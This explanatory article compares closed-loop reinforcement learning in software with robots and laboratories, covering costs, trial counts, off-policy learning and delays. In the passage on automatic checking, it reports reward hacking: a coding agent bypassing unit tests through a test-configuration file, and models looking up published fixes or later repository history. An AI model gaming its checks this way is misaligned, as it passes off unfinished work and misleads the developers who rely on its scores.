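# Why closed-loop reinforcement learning is harder to run in the physical domain than in software

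## What does closed-loop reinforcement learning need, and how does software supply it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scored attempts. A learning algorithm changes the system so that it does more of what scored well. This requires a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, but no examples of correct behaviour. For decades researchers applied the method mainly to games, simulated control problems and robots. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have also used it on a large scale to improve language models at mathematics, programming and office work.

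Reinforcement learning is closed-loop when the results of the system's actions feed back into what happens next. In software, this loop can run cheaply and at great scale. With a robot, a chemistry laboratory or a prototype engine, each attempt takes time and money, may break something, and yields only a little information. A language model learning to fix bugs, by contrast, has a good supply of almost everything the loop needs.

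### One bug fix, from report to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs such training. Each task consists of a written report of a fault, a copy of the program's source code from before the repair, and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run parts of the code and check the results. The code sits in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and processes. Amazon uses containers, a lightweight kind of sandbox that shares the host machine's operating-system core. The model reads the report, opens files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns. When it stops, the training software extracts the edits as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the code in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. A patch that fails the tests scores zero.

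The language model in this example is the policy, meaning the system being trained, seen as a rule that maps observations to actions. The environment is everything the policy acts on, including what its actions cause. Here that means the files, the installed packages and any process the model starts. A trial, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from untouched code to scored patch. The reward is the number that scores the trial, and the verifier is the test, instrument or judge that produces it. The same terms apply to a robot arm learning to insert a plug. Its environment includes the plug, the socket and the friction between them, and its verifier may be a force sensor or a person watching.

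### One training step

A single score is of little use by itself, since a patch may pass because the policy is capable or because the bug is easy. Many current methods therefore compare several attempts at the same task. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

A GRPO step begins with the policy attempting one task several times. Language models pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, so the attempts differ. The verifier scores each attempt, and the algorithm then works out how far each score lies from the rest of its group:

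*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose 16 attempts at a bug produce four passes, worth 1 each, and twelve failures, worth 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the choices in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. To keep the change small, it stops crediting an attempt once its probability has moved beyond a set ratio, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The updated policy then makes the next batch of attempts. A round is one cycle of proposing trials, running them, reading the results and updating the policy.

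DeepSeek's team trained the R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts per step (16 at each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million scored attempts in all. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model answered each training question in one go, without a container to work in. For programming questions, a compiler and prepared test cases supplied the reward.

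If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, the comparison gives the algorithm no direction in which to move the weights, because every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that reuses earlier attempts, is partly a response to this problem. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a coding run in which, on average, the policy solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The average reward stayed flat, and the hardware that updates the weights spent 74% of its time waiting for usable data. Many training recipes now drop problems on which all attempts score the same before the update, as *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues) explains, but the attempts have already used computing time by then.

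Tasks have to be near the limit of what the policy can do, and they have to get harder as it improves. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell training tasks to them. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that start at 0% and become learnable later, and retiring tasks once the policy passes them about 70% of the time. Hard tasks also need larger groups of attempts. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 attempts as the usual number, and 64 for tasks as difficult as writing fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. The policy learns little from a rare success, and this matters far more when each attempt occupies a real machine.

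### Training loops, experiment loops and fixed logs

"Closed-loop AI" covers two arrangements that need very different amounts of data. In a training loop, such as GRPO, trial results change the policy itself, in practice its weights. In an experiment loop, the results only change what a fixed model or optimiser tries next.

Google's AlphaEvolve is an experiment loop in software. A language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones become the starting point for further proposals. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this a clever form of guess-and-check and points out that it aims to solve a single problem, so its solutions don't have to generalize to others. The search produces a better program but leaves the language model unchanged.

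*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) uses "closed loop" for both experiment loops and training loops. One of its cases, an OpenAI demonstration, is an experiment loop in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory protocol, received the results and tried again with no person in between. The other is Periodic Labs, a start-up that plans to train a model on rewards from its own physical laboratory, which would be a training loop. A model in an experiment loop can take in an experiment's full readout, reason about it, and gain something from a few dozen trials. A training loop that uses GRPO reduces each trial to one number and applies that number to every choice made during the trial, which is a large part of why it uses millions of trials. A successful experiment loop is therefore weak evidence that a training loop would work in the same laboratory.

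Learning from fixed logs differs from both because it involves no new trials. The trainer takes a record of earlier behaviour and adjusts the policy to imitate or improve on the best of it. AI companies also do this with successful coding attempts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought laboratories behind the frontier tended to use it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. This method can learn from one good example, whereas GRPO needs several attempts that differ in quality.

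A log, however, shows only what followed from the old policy's actions. Cheng and colleagues contrast ordinary training, where the data stay the same throughout, with reinforcement learning, where every update to the policy changes the data it produces next. Once the new policy begins to act differently, only a fresh trial can show the consequences. Training can still work with somewhat old data. In two of their runs, Chen and colleagues allowed attempts from a policy up to 16 updates old, because always waiting for fresh attempts would have left expensive hardware idle. Beyond some point, though, stale data degrade the learning.

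### What a software trial costs

The most explicit estimate of the compute cost of training on a task is in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), from Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks. It assumes that one attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50. With 64 attempts, a task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs.

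The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. In the company's experience, the typical figure at the time was about 100,000, which gives $96 per run. The $15 was the price xAI charged outside customers for its Grok 4 model, so it reflects what the computing time could have earned, and providing it presumably cost less. Erdil and colleagues took the group of 64 from the DeepSeek-R1 run, but DeepSeek reports a group of 16, which lowers the two totals to $120 and $600. Mechanize also has an interest in the conclusion that laboratories should pay more for each task. The estimate still holds up as an order of magnitude, at a few dollars for each attempt at a demanding software task and perhaps $100 to $500 for each task in each run.

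Nearly all of this money pays for the model's own computation. Yan and colleagues estimate that in three of Amazon's training campaigns the sandboxes cost between 1.7 and 4.0% as much as the GPUs. If that ratio held for Mechanize's $7.50 attempt, which comes from a different set-up, the environment would cost about 13 to 30 cents. The model also takes up most of the time. In sampled traces, Amazon's sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action. Engineers do worry about the remainder, and *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the delay that creating and running the environment adds to each attempt. But the environment is still a small part of the cost in software, whereas in a biology laboratory, where Kourabi and Patel put a single experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, it is most of the cost.

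Making the tasks also costs money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Replicas of whole applications cost more. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good imitation of a product such as Slack costs around $300,000. These are one-off expenses, so a $2,000 task used in five runs of 64 attempts each adds $6.25 per attempt, and a $200 task adds 63 cents.

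Bug-fixing tasks take even less work to create, because programmers have left a public record of faults, repairs and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, that began with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human repair, all the failing tests passed after it, and the repair broke nothing that had worked before. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model. A related method has a language model plant new bugs in working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. In both cases, the verifier is a set of tests that programmers had already written for other purposes.

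### Five properties of a software trial

Training compares groups of attempts over thousands of rounds, so it needs a very large number of trials, and each must be cheap. Trials must also be fast, because each round starts from the weights the last one produced, and extra machines add attempts to a round without shortening it. A policy that only repeated its safest behaviour would give the algorithm nothing to compare, so many attempts will fail, and failure must be harmless. Attempts at the same task are comparable only if they start in the same state, so the environment must be resettable. The surest way to reset it is to discard the used copy and start a new one. Finally, a machine must check the outcomes, because people cannot mark millions of attempts by hand.

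The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Wei have drawn up similar lists. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), asks that an environment be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Wei focuses on the verifier and wants agreement on what counts as a good solution, checks that take seconds and can run many at a time, little noise, and scores that rank solutions by quality. He holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he attributes faster progress in the digital domain than in the physical one to faster iteration. His main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. He concedes that a benchmark without those qualities would struggle to become popular, so this evidence cannot really separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of choosing what to measure.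 Neither list includes harmlessness, which people who work in software seldom have to think about.

Software meets the five demands unevenly. It does best on cost, as the number of environments that laboratories run at once suggests. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system of about 160 machines that serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with about 380,000 alive at the peak and up to 32,000 for a single job. One machine can hold at least 3,200 containers. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a capacity of 10,000 parallel environments for a model that operates phones and computers. Amplify Partners' *behind the scenes of modal sandboxes*, an investor's article about the sandbox company Modal, says one unnamed major laboratory runs about 100,000 at once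 and aims for a million.

Software trials also use so few resources that a system can discard many of them. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the system started more attempts than it needed and discarded 60% of them, because waiting for the slowest would have been less efficient.

Software meets the need for speed less fully. A typical sandbox in DeepSeek's system lives for 15 to 17 minutes, and the slowest 1% last more than three hours. One straggler in Chen and colleagues' experiments took 7,500 seconds, over two hours. Software's speed advantage therefore comes more from running thousands of trials in parallel than from each trial being short. The result delay, which is the time between starting a trial and learning its reward, grows as tasks grow. Barber and Denain found increasing interest in long tasks that run across several applications, which will bring software somewhat closer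 to the physical case.

Failures in a sandbox are mostly harmless, though isolating the sandbox takes work. Huang and colleagues describe agents damaging their own environments and occasionally crashing the underlying kernel, often by running ordinary commands that had unintended effects. The usual remedy is to restart or replace the affected environment.

Software differs most sharply from physical systems in how exactly it can be copied. All 16 attempts at a bug can start from the same stored image, identical to the last byte. DeepSeek's system can save a sandbox partway through a run and restore it as a new one, and *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and rolls back sandboxes in milliseconds by storing only what has changed. Cleaning up a used environment is harder, even in software. When Yan and colleagues tried to reuse grading sandboxes, their checks rejected 8 of 64,199 on one set of tasks but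 23.7% on another, where running the tests left rebuilt files behind. By default, they still use a fresh sandbox for each grading.

A laboratory can copy only the software it controls, so developers build imitations of systems such as live shopping sites and other companies' databases. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of these imitations are buggy and useless. According to *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), simulated applications leave out hidden state and real side effects, and faithful training still depends on running the actual software, which is expensive. A policy can therefore perform worse on the real system than on the imitation, so software has a reality gap too.

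Automatic checking is the least reliable of the properties that software supplies. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, which are repairs already known to be correct, under several conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them varied. Eleven of the 15 changed when the sandbox had no outbound network access. On two tasks, an empty patch, which changes nothing, passed the tests. Amazon now checks before training that each task accepts its reference patch and rejects an empty one.

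Policies also find ways to score without doing the task. An earlier Amazon agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and the trainer now excludes such files from the patch. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as their main concern about quality. A model may search for a published solution or look for the fix in the repository's later history, and one founder said that preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

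Code that passes its unit tests without exploiting them may still not be the best design. Another researcher said that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. Pass-or-fail tests reward them all equally, so training doesn't favor the better designs.

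## What does a physical trial cost, and how many are needed?

Computation is most of the cost of a software trial, but a physical trial also incurs costs for machine time, materials, labour, equipment wear and floor space. The share of each cost differs so much between a tabletop robot and a biology laboratory that the two need separate estimates.

### A minute of a robot's time

Machine time on a robot is cheap. *Models Matter* (2026), a study that ran 462,000 trials on real robot arms, spreads the $60,000 price of an industrial system over 20,000 working hours, which comes to $3 an hour, or 5 cents for a one-minute trial. The electricity for 100 trials, about 87 kilojoules, costs less than a cent at ordinary prices. The arm and its controller used 42 kilojoules, a nearby PC used 38.5, and training and running the neural networks used less than 7. A larger policy would use more, but these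 proportions are close to the reverse of those in software.

Trials wear out the parts as well as the robot. The policies in this study had to push plugs, connectors and socket wrenches into place, and a policy that is still exploring often pushes in the wrong direction. In the most destructive setting run on all 22 tasks, policies trained with one algorithm damaged 26 objects and those trained with another damaged 31, over 33,000 trials each. That is roughly one object every 1,100 to 1,300 trials. The cost of this damage depends on the part, since a prototype is much more expensive to replace than a household plug.

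Labour costs far more than either. The most detailed recent figures come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task to record a demonstration. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) compares the cost of generating such recordings artificially with the cost of using human operators. Its team recorded 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel. The operator spent 36 to 65 seconds on each demonstration to obtain 11 to 28 seconds of data, and the rest of the time went to resets and pauses.

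The team assumed a North American wage of $40 an hour, a quarter of recordings discarded, 45% extra for supervision and checking, and 30 cents for processing. On those assumptions, a demonstration costs roughly $1.10 to $1.70, excluding the robot, premises and set-up. The team's own figure is $2.86 per episode because it calculates labour costs from the length of its simulated episodes, which are longer. The estimate rests partly on a web survey by an AI model, and the plausible range is wide, from $190 to $520 per usable hour of data. A supplier in China quoted about $117 per hour for the complete service. None of these figures includes a separate price for floor space.

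Reinforcement learning doesn't need a person to steer the robot, but someone may still have to put objects back, clear jams and watch for trouble. If one attendant paid $40 an hour looks after a single robot, a one-minute trial costs 67 cents in labour and 5 cents in machine time. The cost of a robot trial therefore depends mostly on how many robots one person can look after.

### Laboratory experiments

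Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, and list materials, electricity, equipment and laboratory space among the expenses. They observe that each dollar buys far less data than it does in software, where a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial cost.

That comparison holds for short coding tasks and weakens for long ones. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $202,000, or just under 4 cents for each of the 5.3 million attempts. At that rate, 64 attempts cost about $2.40. At the $7.50 that Mechanize estimated for a demanding task, 64 attempts cost $480, so even then a software developer gets 64 results for what a laboratory may spend on one biological experiment.

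The cost per sample is harder to estimate in materials synthesis. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026) describes throughput as the limit, because AI can propose candidate materials far faster than ordinary laboratories can make and test them. The study addresses this with a laboratory in which robots handle the samples and language-model agents help decide what to make next. The laboratory does solid-state synthesis, in which chemists typically heat mixed powders until they react.

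### The price of 1.58 million attempts

DeepSeek's coding tasks show roughly what these prices mean at the scale of modern training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a training set with 24,667 of them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 64 attempts per question. At that rate, the coding tasks would require 24,667 × 64, or about 1.58 million attempts. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may not have run this combination. With 16 attempts per question, as in the R1 run, every total below would be a quarter as large.

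| Kind of trial | Cost per trial | Cost of 1.58 million |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer, at R1-Zero's cost | $0.04 | $60,000 |
| One-minute robot trial, machine time only | $0.05 | $79,000 |
| One-minute robot trial with its own attendant | $0.72 | $1.1 million |
| Demanding software task, at Mechanize's estimate | $7.50 | $12 million |
| Inexpensive laboratory experiment | $100 | $158 million |
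| Biological experiment in the middle of the range | $1,000 | $1.6 billion |

Time is a bigger obstacle than money for a tabletop robot. Even with a full-time attendant, a one-minute trial costs less than a tenth as much as a demanding coding attempt. But a single robot would need three years of nonstop work to finish the trials, and it would reach the end of its 20,000-hour working life first. A hundred robots could finish in 11 days, using the same number of machine-hours. In the laboratory, extra equipment also shortens the wait but does not reduce the $158 million cost. The length of a trial, and whether it can run in parallel with others, is a separate problem from its price.

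The example also understates how many trials training takes. It counts one pass over the coding tasks, but R1-Zero's training made 1.6 passes over its questions, and DeepSeek's team generated another 85,000 prompts for tasks that involve using software tools.

### Why learning takes so many trials

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Theorists have proved that in the worst case any learning algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

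*SA ÷ ((1 − γ)³ε²)*

A sample here is a single step, meaning one action in one state and its result, so a trial supplies many samples. S is the number of possible states of the environment, and A is the number of actions available in each. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ to the power t, so in effect only about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps count, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The acceptable error, ε (epsilon), is how far the learned policy's expected total reward may fall below the best possible, with each step's reward between 0 and 1.

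A simple case shows where the cube comes from. Suppose a walking robot earns one point for every step until it falls, and it falls on 1% of steps. With γ at 0.99, its expected total is about 50 points. A small error in the estimated chance of falling changes this total a lot because the error acts again at every step. To get the total right to within one point, the learner must estimate the chance of falling to within 0.04 percentage points, which takes about 62,000 observed steps. If the robot looks twice as far ahead and falls half as often, the same accuracy takes about 500,000 steps, eight times as many.

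The factor SA appears because, in the worst case, observing one action in one state gives no information about any other combination of state and action. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 combinations, each requiring the 62,000 steps, for a total of about 620 million. At ten steps a second, that is about two years of continuous operation. The theorem also makes the problem easier by assuming the learner can sample any state at will, whereas a real robot first has to get there.

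The formula gives no usable number for large pretrained models. A language model's state is the text so far, and its actions are the tens of thousands or more tokens it could write next. There are more possible texts than any training run could visit, so the bound implies that learning would take an impractical number of attempts. Yet R1-Zero improved greatly in 5.3 million attempts, because what it learned on one problem carried over to others and its earlier training on text had already made sensible answers fairly probable. The theorem covers the hardest possible environments, where neither advantage exists, so it doesn't show whether a pretrained robot policy needs millions of trials or a few hundred.

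The ε² term carries over in a weaker form, since averaging out chance works the same way for any learner. If a policy passes a task 25% of the time, estimating that rate from 16 attempts gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points, and 64 attempts reduce it to about 5. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, whether each costs 4 cents or $1,000.

### Throwing trials away and reusing them

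The number of trials also depends on how many times an algorithm can learn from each one. GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are on-policy methods, which learn from attempts by the current policy or a very recent version of it. They estimate how the average reward would change if the current policy's choices became slightly more or less probable. Attempts by an older policy distort this estimate because they overrepresent the choices that policy favoured.

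In principle, the trainer can correct for this by weighting each old attempt by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it, but the weights soon become extreme. If an attempt consists of 1,000 choices and the new policy makes each of them 1% more probable than the old one did, the new policy is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole attempt (1.01 to the power of 1,000). That attempt then dominates the average.

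For this reason, DeepSeek used each batch of attempts only once when training R1-Zero. The system generated 8,192 attempts at a time and divided them into 16 batches. When training V3.2, the team also left out failed attempts that the updated policy had become much less likely to produce, because including them could make training unstable. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a model on correct answers from its original version with training it on correct answers from its latest version. The two approaches did about equally well at first, but later in training the latest version's answers gave clearly better results.

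Off-policy methods learn something that stays true when the policy changes. A common choice is the value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, give the standard update:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]*

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that followed, and α is the size of the adjustment. The "max" term is the value of the best action available in the new state. The update doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. If a gripper moves a centimetre to the left and touches a cup, the record of that step is equally useful whichever policy chose the movement. The trainer can therefore store every step and learn from it many times.

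Reusing earlier data can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that MPO, an off-policy method, matches the best results on many simulated control tasks with about a tenth of the samples PPO needs. However, when data is reused, the value estimate can be too high for actions that nobody has tried, and taking the maximum over actions then selects those overestimates. Ter and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to train two value functions and use the lower estimate.

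Language-model developers mostly do without this kind of reuse. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a value function for a language model is typically another model of similar size, and GRPO exists partly to avoid needing one. Discarding attempts makes sense when computation is the main cost and more attempts are easy to get. On physical equipment, reusing them makes more sense because extra computation costs little compared with extra trials. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that many real systems exist as a single copy, so training on hundreds of copies in parallel, the usual remedy in simulation, is seldom possible.

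Off-policy learning alone does not reduce the number of trials to a practical level for a laboratory. In simulated tests, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave each algorithm 30,000 episodes per task, which would take one robot three weeks at a minute per episode. *Models Matter* tested the off-policy method SAC alongside PPO on 22 insertion tasks, with 500 real trials per run. Under both methods, most combinations of task and set-up ended with success rates below 20%. The paper also tested a controller in which engineers had already laid out the phases of an insertion, leaving 33 settings to learn. This controller needed 160 trials per task and ended with a 100% success rate on all 22.

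The result shows how many trials prior knowledge can save. It is weaker evidence against neural-network policies in general, since 500 trials is a small number for training them. The robots also knew the exact target position and worked with rigid fixtures, which made the task easier for every method. In other recent work, robots have learned precise skills with modest amounts of real practice, often by starting from human demonstrations.

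### From grasping farms to human operators

Before such methods matured, Google researchers tried to get enough trials by using more robots. Sergey Levine and colleagues reported in 2016 that a group of 6 to 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over two months. Grasping suited this approach because it needed little human help. The robot could check for itself whether it was holding something, then drop the object back into the bin to reset the scene.

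QT-Opt, which Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues published in 2018, applied off-policy learning to about 580,000 grasps that seven robots had made over about four months. Trained on the stored grasps alone, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. Another 28,000 new grasps raised this to 96%, so even a method built to reuse old data benefited from a small amount of new data. Both collections were large for robotics, but the larger was just over a third the size of the 1.58 million attempts in the example above, and the robots learned essentially one skill from each.

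Robot developers now rely much more on demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes factories full of people who do nothing but teleoperate robots, producing recordings that developers then train a model to imitate. Potter notes that language models could start from an enormous stock of existing text, with GPT-3 alone using about 300 billion tokens, but no comparable public stock of robot data exists. He says the biggest drawback of teleoperation is probably its cost, since every recording occupies a robot and a person. Operators also often can't feel the object the robot is handling, and only a fraction of the recordings prove useful.

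Demonstrations usually succeed, unlike trials by an untrained policy, and a pretrained model can learn a lot from a few of them. *PyRUA-DataFarm* further trained π0.5, an existing model for controlling robots, on 100 real demonstrations of each of its five tasks. The resulting policies succeeded in 84 of 100 test trials, but only 46 when the table was covered with an unfamiliar cloth and the colour of the light was changed. A hundred demonstrations per task were enough to teach the tasks in one setting but not to make the skills robust to changes in that setting. The paper uses simulated recordings as an alternative to real demonstrations to improve robustness.

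### Cheaper arms

Hardware has become much less expensive. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes a complete tabletop system whose parts cost less than €5,000, excluding sales tax and computing. The industrial-grade arm cost €3,403, the gripper €445 and the depth camera €303. Plappert estimates that the tabletop system he used at OpenAI around 2019 and 2020 cost roughly ten times as much. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The new system has only one arm, which rules out jobs such as folding a shirt. It also stands beside his desk rather than in an enclosure, so the lighting, background and camera positions change over time. Plappert regards this as an advantage because useful robots will have to cope with such conditions.

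At this price a hundred arms would cost under €500,000, so a small company could afford a fleet the size of Google's. But the saving applies only to the machine, which was already the smaller part of a trial's cost. A full-time attendant at $40 an hour costs more than one of these systems within about a month.

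## How do slow physical processes limit learning?

Cheaper robot arms let a company run more trials at once, but they don't speed up the physical process in each trial. Two kinds of delay limit learning. Control delay, the time between observing a system and an action taking effect within a trial, makes the task itself harder to learn. Result delay, the wait for a trial's reward, limits how often the policy can learn from what happened. A robot arm picking up a cup may have a control delay of a tenth of a second and a result delay of ten seconds. For a battery on a test bench, control delay may not matter because the charging current follows a fixed schedule, but the result delay may be months.

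### Control delay

The files in a sandbox stay the same while a language model works out its next command, and a simulator can pause while the policy computes an action. *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche et al., 2025) points out that a real robot can't be paused this way, so the state may have changed by the time the action arrives.

Robot policies are now large enough that the time they take to compute an action matters. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, a 2025 study of robots that take 50 commands a second, measured a delay of about six commands, or 120 milliseconds, between an observation and the resulting action. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it practically unattainable to finish the computation within a single control step, and predicts that larger models and faster control will make the problem worse.

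Most of these policies therefore produce a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they run. While the policy computes the next chunk, the robot can either pause or continue with the old one. According to *FutureRTC* (2026), pausing interrupts the movement, while continuing means the new chunk is based on an outdated observation, so the movement can jerk where the two chunks meet. In the 2025 experiments, one method smoothed the joins by averaging overlapping chunks. When the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the arm oscillated so strongly that it triggered its protective stop.

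A policy can't always choose the best next command from a delayed observation alone. Suppose a camera shows a cart rolling towards a wall, and three commands are already on their way to the motor. The cart will stop in time if all three are "brake" but hit the wall if all three are "accelerate". The observation is identical in both cases, but the best next command differs. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next (the Markov property), and delay breaks this assumption.

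The most direct remedy in the survey by Alves Neto (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, is to add the recent history to the state. With a constant delay of d steps and a fully visible system, the last d actions are enough:

*augmented state = (last observed state, the d actions chosen since)*

If the original problem has S states and A possible actions, and the delay is d steps, the new one has S × A^d states. With ten actions and a delay of three steps, that is 10³, or 1,000, times as many states. The worst-case bound on learning grows in proportion to the number of states, so the imaginary robot that needed two years of continuous operation would now need about 2,000 years.

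That figure greatly overstates the problem for a learner that uses the structure of the delay. The queue of pending actions moves forward one place at each step, and its contents don't affect the physics of the cart. A learner that models the physics has to learn only the original combinations of state and action, and can then predict forward through the queue. But its errors accumulate over the d steps, and it can't foresee a disturbance that arrives during the delay. Policies that take the whole queue as input have a milder version of the original problem. For an arm with seven joints and a delay of six steps, the queue adds 42 numbers to the input, and Alves Neto warns that longer inputs can reduce sample efficiency.

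El Asri and colleagues study delays caused by the policy's own computation. A policy that needs d steps to compute misses the observations in between and has to choose d actions at once, so the number of possible choices also rises to A^d. Their controller plans enough actions to cover the time it needs to compute the next plan. If planning takes 70 milliseconds and the robot needs a command every 20, each plan must cover at least four commands. They trained the controller directly on a real Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm with a pendulum hanging from its end that the controller must swing upright and balance. With limited data, it learned better than the other methods they tried. They built known physics into the controller's model because the model's errors have more time to grow over longer plans.

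### Delays that vary

On a wireless network, the delay changes from moment to moment, so the policy can't know in advance when an action will arrive. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the policy sees only part of the system and observations arrive out of order, the state has to include every observation still in transit. The number of possible states then grows exponentially. The paper's method uses a learned model to fill in for missing observations and recomputes its estimate when a late one arrives.

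A common alternative is to hold every action until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant, but the robot always reacts as slowly as it would under the longest delay. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) avoids this by having the policy send a table of actions instead of a single one, with a row for each possible arrival time. A small program on the robot measures the delay with its own clock, picks the matching row and carries out its first action, then continues along the row if no newer table arrives. To fill in a row, the policy has to predict which of its earlier actions the robot will carry out before the new table arrives. It does this by assuming that the earlier tables will take as long to arrive as this one.

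Wikman and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with five patterns of delay, training for a million steps each time. They generated three of the patterns by computer and recorded the other two on real Wi-Fi networks. The main comparison covers three of the five patterns, or 15 cases, and the method earned the highest average reward in 14 of them. Its largest absolute margin was on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah with delays recorded on a university library's Wi-Fi, where it scored 8,369 and the next best method scored 4,159.

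Part of this margin comes from how the methods were compared. The strongest competing methods assume a constant delay, and in these tests they had to assume the worst case. When the team also tested them with shorter assumed delays, the new method's lead was much narrower, though it was still the best in 15 of the 25 cases across all five patterns. The new method also depends on delays changing gradually, as the recorded Wi-Fi delays mostly did. All the robots were simulated, although some of the delays were real.

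### Rounds in a year

Better algorithms and faster chips can reduce control delay, but result delay often comes from the process under study, such as a chemical reaction, a growing cell culture or a part wearing out, and computation doesn't speed these up. Result delay limits the number of rounds. A one-hour test allows at most 8,760 rounds a year, and a 90-day test allows four.

A large training run can use hundreds of rounds. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 updates, and each group of 16 shared one batch of fresh attempts, which makes 650 rounds. The table shows how long 650 rounds would take for each trial length if the next round always started immediately, with no time for preparation, resets or updates.

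| Length of one trial | Rounds per year, at most | Time for 650 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 35,040 | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 27 days |
| 4 days | 91 | 7 years |
| 40 days | 9 | 71 years |
| 90 days | 4 | 160 years |

Running more trials in parallel produces more data per round of learning but does not increase the number of rounds. A company that runs 90-day tests on 1,600 prototypes instead of 16 prototypes gets 100 times as many results and cuts the chance error in an average by a factor of ten. But it can still update the policy only four times a year, and all 1,600 prototypes in a round come from the same version of it.

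Slow trials limit learning more when the results of one round determine which trials are worth running next. A robot learning to pour a drink has to grasp the bottle first. Until it can, no trial reaches the pouring stage. A thousand robots running the same untrained policy will all fail, so the algorithm has no successes to compare with the failures. The policy can learn each stage only after it has mostly mastered the one before. Long tasks therefore need many successive rounds, no matter how many trials each round includes, unless demonstrations start the policy close to success.

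Other problems need very few rounds of experiments. If engineers can list all the candidates in advance and test each one directly, a single round is enough, provided they have enough equipment to test them all at once. If they don't, they can run a few rounds and drop the weaker candidates after each. Discarding half each time reduces 224 candidates to one in eight rounds, and a million in 20. The search can be faster still when similar candidates give similar results, because each test also gives information about candidates like the one tested. A review of battery research, *Data-driven interfacial regulations through molecular additive screening for batteries and electrocatalysis*, describes a search for electrolyte solvents that began with sparse data and found four high-performing solvent systems in seven rounds.

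### Idle processors and outdated weights

Long trials also make it harder to supply current data to the processors that update the policy. If each trial takes four days, the processors can either wait for the results or continue training on results from an older policy. At one update an hour, the results of a four-day trial would come from a policy that is 96 updates out of date. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of at most 16 updates in two of their coding runs.

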